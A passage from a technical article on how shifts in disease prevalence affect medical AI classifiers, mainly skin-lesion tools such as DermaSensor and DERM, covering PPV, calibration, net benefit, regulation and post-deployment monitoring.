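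1. Test whether the outputs or the features differ between the two sets. If neither does, stop.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's output.
3. Resample the reference images to that prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
5. If it remains, compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling and now agree, both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, attribute the shift to the images alone.

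Roschewitz and colleagues tested this procedure on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, drawing each test set 200 times. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of changes in equipment. Neither kind of comparison would have been enough alone, because output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women on chest X-rays, and feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts.

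The reviewers' comments, published with the 2025 conference version of the paper by Roschewitz and colleagues, include two objections that still matter. The first is that the separate network might not encode the property that has changed, in which case the test would miss it. The second is that the experiments only identified the shift and did not show that a correction chosen on that basis helps. The reviews also led the researchers to fix their definition of prevalence shift, which had held P(Y | X) constant instead of P(X | Y).

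Melanomas are so rare that the procedure could miss a change in how they look. At the 1.76% prevalence of ISIC 2020, a set of 500 images would contain about nine melanomas, so such a change would barely affect the features of the set as a whole. The procedure could then report a pure prevalence shift even though sensitivity had fallen badly. It is better at detecting a new mix of benign lesions, which make up nearly all the images. It would classify that as a change in the images, which is at least a warning not to rely on prior correction alone.

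Even when their images look alike, two hospitals may draw the line between an atypical mole and an early melanoma in different places. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, calls this annotation shift, a change in how doctors turn the same underlying disease into a label. To check for it, Ianatchkova proposes training a model at each hospital and testing it at the other. If hospital A labels borderline lesions as melanoma and hospital B does not, A's model will seem to raise false alarms at B, and B's model will seem to miss melanomas at A. Ianatchkova found such asymmetries in simulations and in X-rays of arthritic hips. However, two models trained at different prevalences could err in the same directions, so a developer should apply prior correction before attributing the pattern to annotation shift.

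The list of possible diagnoses can differ too. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a group of patients whose labels had no equivalent for a class used elsewhere. The methods it tested for estimating class frequencies and detecting mismatches did not reveal the missing class, which could be found only from the documentation of how doctors had labelled the patients.

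A clinic may instead want probabilities that stay reasonably well calibrated whatever the shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). In two of the tasks, on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the equipment, the patients and the prevalence all changed together. For single models, the most reliable approach was to fit the temperature on the original validation images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. Presumably adding these pictures lowers the model's confidence in general. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging several models also helped.

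For single models, adding the textures sometimes made calibration much worse on images like those in the training data. None of these methods uses the new clinic's prevalence, so the clinic still has to correct for the change in prevalence separately.

### What labelled local cases add

A clinic that has confirmed diagnoses for some of its own lesions can correct a shift without knowing its cause. In the camera example, raising every raw score by 0.5 adds exactly 1 to the log-odds. Fitting a temperature and a constant to local cases would give a constant of −1, which would cancel the increase and restore the lost accuracy. The same fit would correct for a change in prevalence, or for both changes at once.

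Local labels are necessary when the correct label for a given image has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates this with a text classifier that can decline to answer. When requests outside its categories rose to 30% of the total, its precision (PPV) fell to 0.753. Reweighting for the known new share restored precision to 0.935, although the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, only new labels helped, because the requests contained no information that could correct the error.

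Labels from a low-prevalence clinic give a much more precise estimate of specificity than of sensitivity. If 1,000 lesions include 10 melanomas, the standard error is 0.8 points for a specificity of 93% and 11 points for a sensitivity of 85%. Reducing the error for sensitivity to 5 points would take about 50 melanomas, or 5,000 lesions at 1% prevalence. A clinic can reach that number sooner by adding melanomas from its older records, provided that they resemble those it sees now.

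How the clinic chooses which lesions to label matters as much as how many it labels. The easiest labels to get come from biopsies, but doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them. If the family practice described earlier checked the classifier only against biopsied moles, it might find a specificity near 75%, the figure for atypical lesions, rather than the 93% for all its benign lesions. To measure specificity for all benign lesions, it must also follow up a random sample of the lesions that doctors didn't biopsy.

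## Skin-cancer classifiers at clinical prevalence

Skin cancer is much more common among the lesions doctors biopsy than among those they look at, so a clinic has no single prevalence. The prevalence that matters for a classifier is the one among the lesions doctors will use it on. Biostatistician Steven Skates made this point to a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration, arguing that the target population is people with a lesion, and that melanoma is more common among them than in the whole population (transcript of the *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel*, 2022).

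### How common skin cancer is at each stage of care

The FDA's decision summary on DermaSensor, a handheld device for family doctors, includes prevalence figures from primary care (Innolitics, *DEN230008*, 2024). Thirty primary care physicians in the United States and Australia biopsied 1,579 lesions they suspected of being cancer. Of these, 224 (14.2%) were skin cancers or severely atypical moles, but only 29 (1.8%, or about one in 54) were melanomas.

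At a later stage of care, a family doctor has referred the patient but nobody has taken a biopsy. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS). According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer.

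*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports biopsy results from a specialist clinic at a cancer centre in New York. Of the 603 biopsied lesions in the study, 95 were melanomas. The clinic's doctors also biopsied 408 suspicious lesions that were not in the study, and 25 of those were melanomas.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Prevalence |
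|---|---|---|
| Primary care, US and Australia | Biopsied lesions | 14.2% cancer or severely atypical mole; 1.8% melanoma |
| Urgent referrals, UK | Referrals | 6% skin cancer |
| Specialist clinic, New York | Biopsied lesions in the study | 15.8% melanoma |
| The same clinic | Biopsied lesions outside the study | 6.1% melanoma |
| The same clinic | Visits | 1.5 to 1.8 melanomas per 100 |
| Whole-body photographs (SLICE-3D) | Nearly every visible lesion | 0.1% malignant; 0.04% melanoma |

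A doctor may examine dozens of moles in one visit, so cancer prevalence among examined lesions in New York must be well below the rate per visit. The SLICE-3D dataset probably comes closest to that per-lesion prevalence.

Prevalence among biopsied lesions also depends on how readily doctors biopsy. In one New York clinic, one dermatologist enrolled 1.9 lesions for each melanoma and another enrolled 16.9, which correspond to prevalences of 52% and 6%. Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background*, found similar variation at a German hospital, where doctors performed fewer procedures per melanoma in older patients and in those referred by university dermatologists.

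Specificity also depends on which lesions are tested. Marchetti and colleagues' algorithm correctly classified 45% of the benign lesions from the dermatologist whose ratio was 16.9, but none of the 27 from the dermatologist whose ratio was 1.9. DermaSensor (2026), the manufacturer, states that its device rules out 21–33% of the benign lesions that doctors biopsied and 61–77% of those that worried patients.

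### From prevalence to PPV

Among all lesions, a share π · sensitivity are melanomas that the classifier catches, and a share (1 − π)(1 − specificity) are false alarms. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of both:

PPV = π · sensitivity / [π · sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)].

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and apply it to 10,000 lesions at three prevalences:

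| Prevalence | Melanomas caught | Melanomas missed | False alarms | PPV | Melanomas among cleared lesions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 1,278 | 142 | 1,716 | 43% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1.76% | 158 | 18 | 1,965 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 1,998 | 0.45% | 0.01% | 80% |

PPV falls almost a hundredfold while accuracy changes by about one percentage point. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how likely a positive result is to be correct, though developers may take its stability as a sign of robustness. The number of false alarms also hardly changes, but at 0.1% prevalence a clinic would work through about 2,000 of them to find nine melanomas. Raising PPV to 10% at that prevalence, with the same sensitivity, would require a specificity of 99.2%.

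### Weighing missed melanomas against needless biopsies

At 1.76% prevalence, calling every lesion benign would score higher on accuracy than using this classifier, because accuracy weights a missed melanoma and a needless referral equally.

Net benefit, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues used for ovarian tumours, weights the two errors differently. Written in terms of prevalence, it is

net benefit = π · sensitivity − (1 − π)(1 − specificity) · t/(1 − t).

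Here t is the threshold probability, the risk of melanoma at which a doctor is undecided about a biopsy. A doctor whose t is 5% considers one missed melanoma as bad as 19 needless biopsies. For a given t, net benefit ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost.

Rearranging the formula shows that following a classifier is better than referring nobody if its PPV is above t, and better than referring everybody if the share of melanomas among the lesions it clears is below t. For the doctor with a t of 5%, the classifier in the table meets both conditions at prevalences of 14.2% and 1.76%. At 0.1%, its PPV is below 5%, so referring nobody would be better than following it at its current decision threshold. Raising that threshold might make it useful again.

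Doctors and statisticians disagree widely about t. Marchetti and colleagues consider values from 2% to 20%, which means accepting 49 needless biopsies per melanoma found at the low end and four at the high end. In a study of MelaFind, an earlier skin-lesion device, dermatologists had about 1,400 false positives and two false negatives, so Skates proposed counting a melanoma found as worth 700 correctly cleared lesions, which implies a much more cautious t of about 0.14%. But the ratio of total errors is a doubtful guide to what dermatologists want, because it also depends on how many benign lesions they saw. A dermatologist with that record might still refuse to take 700 more biopsies to find one more melanoma.

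The New York study allows the same calculation for doctors' decisions. The doctors biopsied every lesion but also recorded what they would have done after seeing the algorithm's score. They would have spared 171 of the 508 lesions that were not melanomas and missed four of the 95 melanomas, all invasive. That is about 43 biopsies spared per melanoma missed, so following these decisions would be better than biopsying everything only for someone who would accept fewer than 43 needless biopsies to find one melanoma. Marchetti and colleagues put the limit slightly higher, at 49.

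At a t of 5%, each missed melanoma cancels 19 spared biopsies. The doctors' net saving is then 171 − 4 × 19 = 95 biopsies, or about 16 per 100 lesions, excluding the 22 other skin cancers as in the published analysis. Following the algorithm alone would have spared 190 biopsies and missed three melanomas, for a net saving of 23 per 100 lesions. The comparison is fragile because one more missed melanoma would lower either rate by about three per 100.

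### When the clinic fixes the sensitivity first

Many evaluations set a required sensitivity instead of a value for the threshold t. Marchetti and colleagues chose their threshold in advance to catch 95% of melanomas, and the classifier caught 96.8%.

Setting each model's threshold to reach a target sensitivity removes most of the difference between balanced and natural-frequency training. In the two-Gaussian example, a sensitivity of 90% requires a raw threshold of 0.72, which gives a specificity of 76%. The balanced model assigns that raw score a probability of 0.36, and the natural-frequency model assigns it 0.09. A developer who sets each model's threshold from its scores on melanomas will arrive at these two values, and both models will then refer the same lesions. At the default threshold of 0.5, their sensitivities differ by 30 points.

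Balancing can then help only by improving the ranking so that fewer benign lesions score above the threshold that catches 90% of melanomas. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a gain in AUROC may come from other thresholds. The threshold is also uncertain when melanomas are few. If a developer sets it using 100 melanomas, its sensitivity on new ones has a standard error of about three percentage points.

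Fixing the sensitivity leaves open how many false alarms are acceptable. In the same example, a lesion that scores at the threshold has an 8.6% chance of being a melanoma at 14.2% prevalence, so lowering the threshold just enough to catch one more melanoma adds about 11 false alarms. It adds 98 at 1.76% prevalence and about 1,750 at 0.1%. A clinic that copies a 90% sensitivity target from a referral centre may be accepting a trade-off that its doctors would reject if they saw these numbers.

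### Barrett's oesophagus at 100 to 1

The clearest measurement of the fall in PPV comes from outside dermatology, in patients with Barrett's oesophagus. In this condition, acid reflux has changed the lining of the lower gullet, which raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, but well under 1% a year develop cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a contest to detect early cancerous changes in endoscopic images. Eleven teams trained models on 3,095 images, 158 of them positive.

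The hidden test set had 23,176 negative and 3,232 positive images, a prevalence of 12.2%. The organisers ranked teams by PPV at 90% sensitivity. To simulate routine surveillance, they kept all the negatives, drew positives at random until there was one for every 100 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. The best system's PPV was 0.320 on the full set, but its median PPV at the 100 to 1 ratio was 0.035.

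Prevalence alone explains nearly all of this fall. At 90% sensitivity, the system caught about 2,909 of the positives. A PPV of 0.320 means it also raised about 6,180 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 26.7%. At 100 to 1, the same two rates give

PPV = 0.90 / (0.90 + 100 × 0.267) = 0.033.

The small difference from 0.035 may come from resetting the threshold in each sample, which had only about 230 positives. The system distinguished the classes as well as before, but its false alarms per true detection rose from two to about 28 because cancers were rarer.

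Jaspers and colleagues suggest that future contestants try "prevalence-agnostic" methods, such as learning what normal tissue looks like and flagging anything unusual. These methods need few positive examples and might rank images better, but their PPV still follows the same formula. To reach a PPV of 0.320 at 100 to 1 with 90% sensitivity, any system needs a specificity of 98.1%, compared with the winner's 73.3%.

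The contest provides only indirect evidence on balanced training, because the teams differed in many other ways. The winners, from the German Cancer Research Center, used class weights and balanced sampling for some of their networks. They then recalibrated the combined scores for a ratio of 1 to 100, which kept the images in the same order and so could not have affected the team's rank. The runner-up's description doesn't mention balancing. Prevalence cannot explain why that team's AUROC fell from an average of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images to 0.771 on a separate development set.

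Marchetti and colleagues' two sets of biopsied lesions show a similar result for melanoma without artificial resampling. Melanoma prevalence was 15.8% in the study lesions and 6.1% in the others. AUROC was about 0.86 in both sets, and specificity was similar, at 37.4% and 34.7%. PPV, calculated from the counts, was 22% in the first set and 9% in the second. Applying the first set's sensitivity and specificity to the second set's prevalence also gives a PPV of 9%.

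### DermaSensor in primary care

DermaSensor shines light into a lesion through a fibre-optic tip and classifies the spectrum of the light that scatters back. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists, to help them decide whether to refer patients aged 40 or over. They may use it only on lesions they already find suspicious, and not for screening.

In the study of 1,579 biopsied lesions, the device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. Those figures imply a PPV of 16.6%, barely above the 14.2% prevalence. A negative result was more informative, since only 3.4% of the lesions it cleared were cancers or severely atypical moles.

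The device's high overall sensitivity comes mostly from the two more common cancers, basal and squamous cell carcinoma. It detected 98% of these but only 83% of melanomas (24 of 29). Overall sensitivity is an average weighted by each cancer's share of cases, so it would be lower in a clinic where melanomas made up more of the cancers.

The doctors' assessments of the same lesions had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. Compared with the doctors, the device found about 28 more cancers and raised about 450 more false alarms, or 16 for each extra cancer. If only 3% of lesions were positive and all the rates stayed the same, the device would raise 87 more false alarms for each extra cancer. The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, and because doctors use the device as one piece of information among several.

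When the device gives a positive result, it also shows a score from 1 to 10. Among lesions that scored 10, 61% were actually positive, and the FDA warns that this figure would change with prevalence in real use. If scores were distributed the same way within each class but only 3% of lesions were positive, a lesion that scored 10 would have a 23% chance of being positive.

Studies of how doctors use the device may also overestimate doctors' sensitivity in their own practices. In the first study, 108 doctors judged photographs of 25 malignant and 25 benign lesions. With the device's result, their sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% and their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. Malignant lesions are rarer in practice, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Jaspers and colleagues cite this effect as a reason for computer assistance.

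### DERM in the NHS

DERM, made by Skin Analytics, classifies dermoscopic images of lesions after an urgent referral. If it labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist. NICE cites Skin Analytics data from NHS services, in which DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. These figures are based on only 27,747 of 85,955 lesions, those assessed with a recent version and with a usable final outcome. Lesions that DERM labels benign are less likely to be biopsied, so the data may undercount missed cancers.

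Estimates of specificity vary much more. Two NHS trusts recorded 70% and 73%, one study found 45%, and the company's economic model assumed 42%, based on real-world use. At 6% prevalence and 97% sensitivity, 1,000 referrals would produce these results:

| Specificity | Cancers caught | False alarms | PPV | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 58 of 60 | 254 | 19% | 686 |
| 42% | 58 of 60 | 545 | 10% | 395 |

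The amount of work DERM saves dermatologists therefore depends heavily on an uncertain figure. Human review could reduce the saving further, since a second reader at the two trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges.

In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years of conditional use while the company gathers more evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026, updated the plan for gathering evidence and left the recommendations unchanged. NICE requires, among other conditions, that a health professional must review cases in people with black or brown skin. In the company's data, DERM missed no cancers in this group, but the numbers were small because skin cancer is rare in these patients. Even if DERM had caught ten out of ten cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 74%.

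### What regulators ask for

*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026) moved dermatologists' optical diagnostic devices from the FDA's highest risk class to the middle one, effective 24 April 2026. Manufacturers must show a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions likely to spread, or justify a lower figure on clinical grounds. They must also justify the device's specificity and report results for relevant groups of patients.

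The number of false alarms depends on which lesions a device is tested and used on, as well as on its sensitivity and specificity. The order therefore restricts use to lesions that a trained doctor already finds suspicious, and excludes screening and triage, for which the FDA would need more data. Doctors like the intended users must also select the test lesions, and the manufacturer must justify the number and range of benign lookalikes. At the 2022 meeting, FDA staff had warned that PPV may be poor where skin cancer is rare, and that any one lesion is less likely to be cancerous in screening.

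Manufacturers must also show that doctors diagnose lesions with "superior accuracy" when they use the device, but manufacturers may choose how to measure accuracy, and the result can depend on the measure. In DermaSensor's first study with doctors, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.762 with the device, while the share of correct decisions fell from 63% to 62%. At the 14.2% prevalence of the biopsied lesions, the same sensitivities and specificities would make that share 50% without the device and 41% with it.

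Correcting a device for local prevalence may also require regulatory approval. The two devices already on the US market have fixed algorithms, and a deliberate change to either one needs a new FDA clearance if it is large enough. A manufacturer that recalibrated scores or moved the threshold for a new kind of clinic would have to check whether the change needed clearance.

### What to monitor after deployment

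The 2026 order requires surveillance after a device reaches the market unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes it unnecessary. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such surveillance. They propose one statistical test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. The second test needs confirmed diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or missing.

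For a skin classifier, three quantities together can distinguish the main problems. The table starts from DERM's approximate figures, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 73% at 6% prevalence, and changes one of them at a time:

| Change | Share of lesions flagged | PPV | Cancers per 1,000 cleared lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| Prevalence falls to 3% | 29.1% | 10.0% | 1.3 |
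| Specificity falls to 63% | 40.6% | 14.3% | 3.0 |
| Sensitivity falls to 87% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 11.2 |

Clinics don't need diagnoses to measure the share of lesions flagged, which changes a lot when specificity falls. When prevalence halves, it changes by only 2.1 points, not much more than the 1.5-point standard error from 1,000 lesions. PPV shows the halving much more clearly, and clinics can measure PPV fairly quickly because flagged patients go on to see a dermatologist.

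The most dangerous change is a fall in sensitivity. A ten-point fall would make the clinic miss more than four times as many cancers, but would barely change the share of lesions flagged or PPV. To detect it, the clinic must follow up lesions that the classifier cleared. In a random sample of 1,000 cleared lesions, it would expect two or three cancers before the fall and 11 after it. Cancer registries could supply the same information at lower cost, but a missed cancer appears in them only after someone else has diagnosed it.
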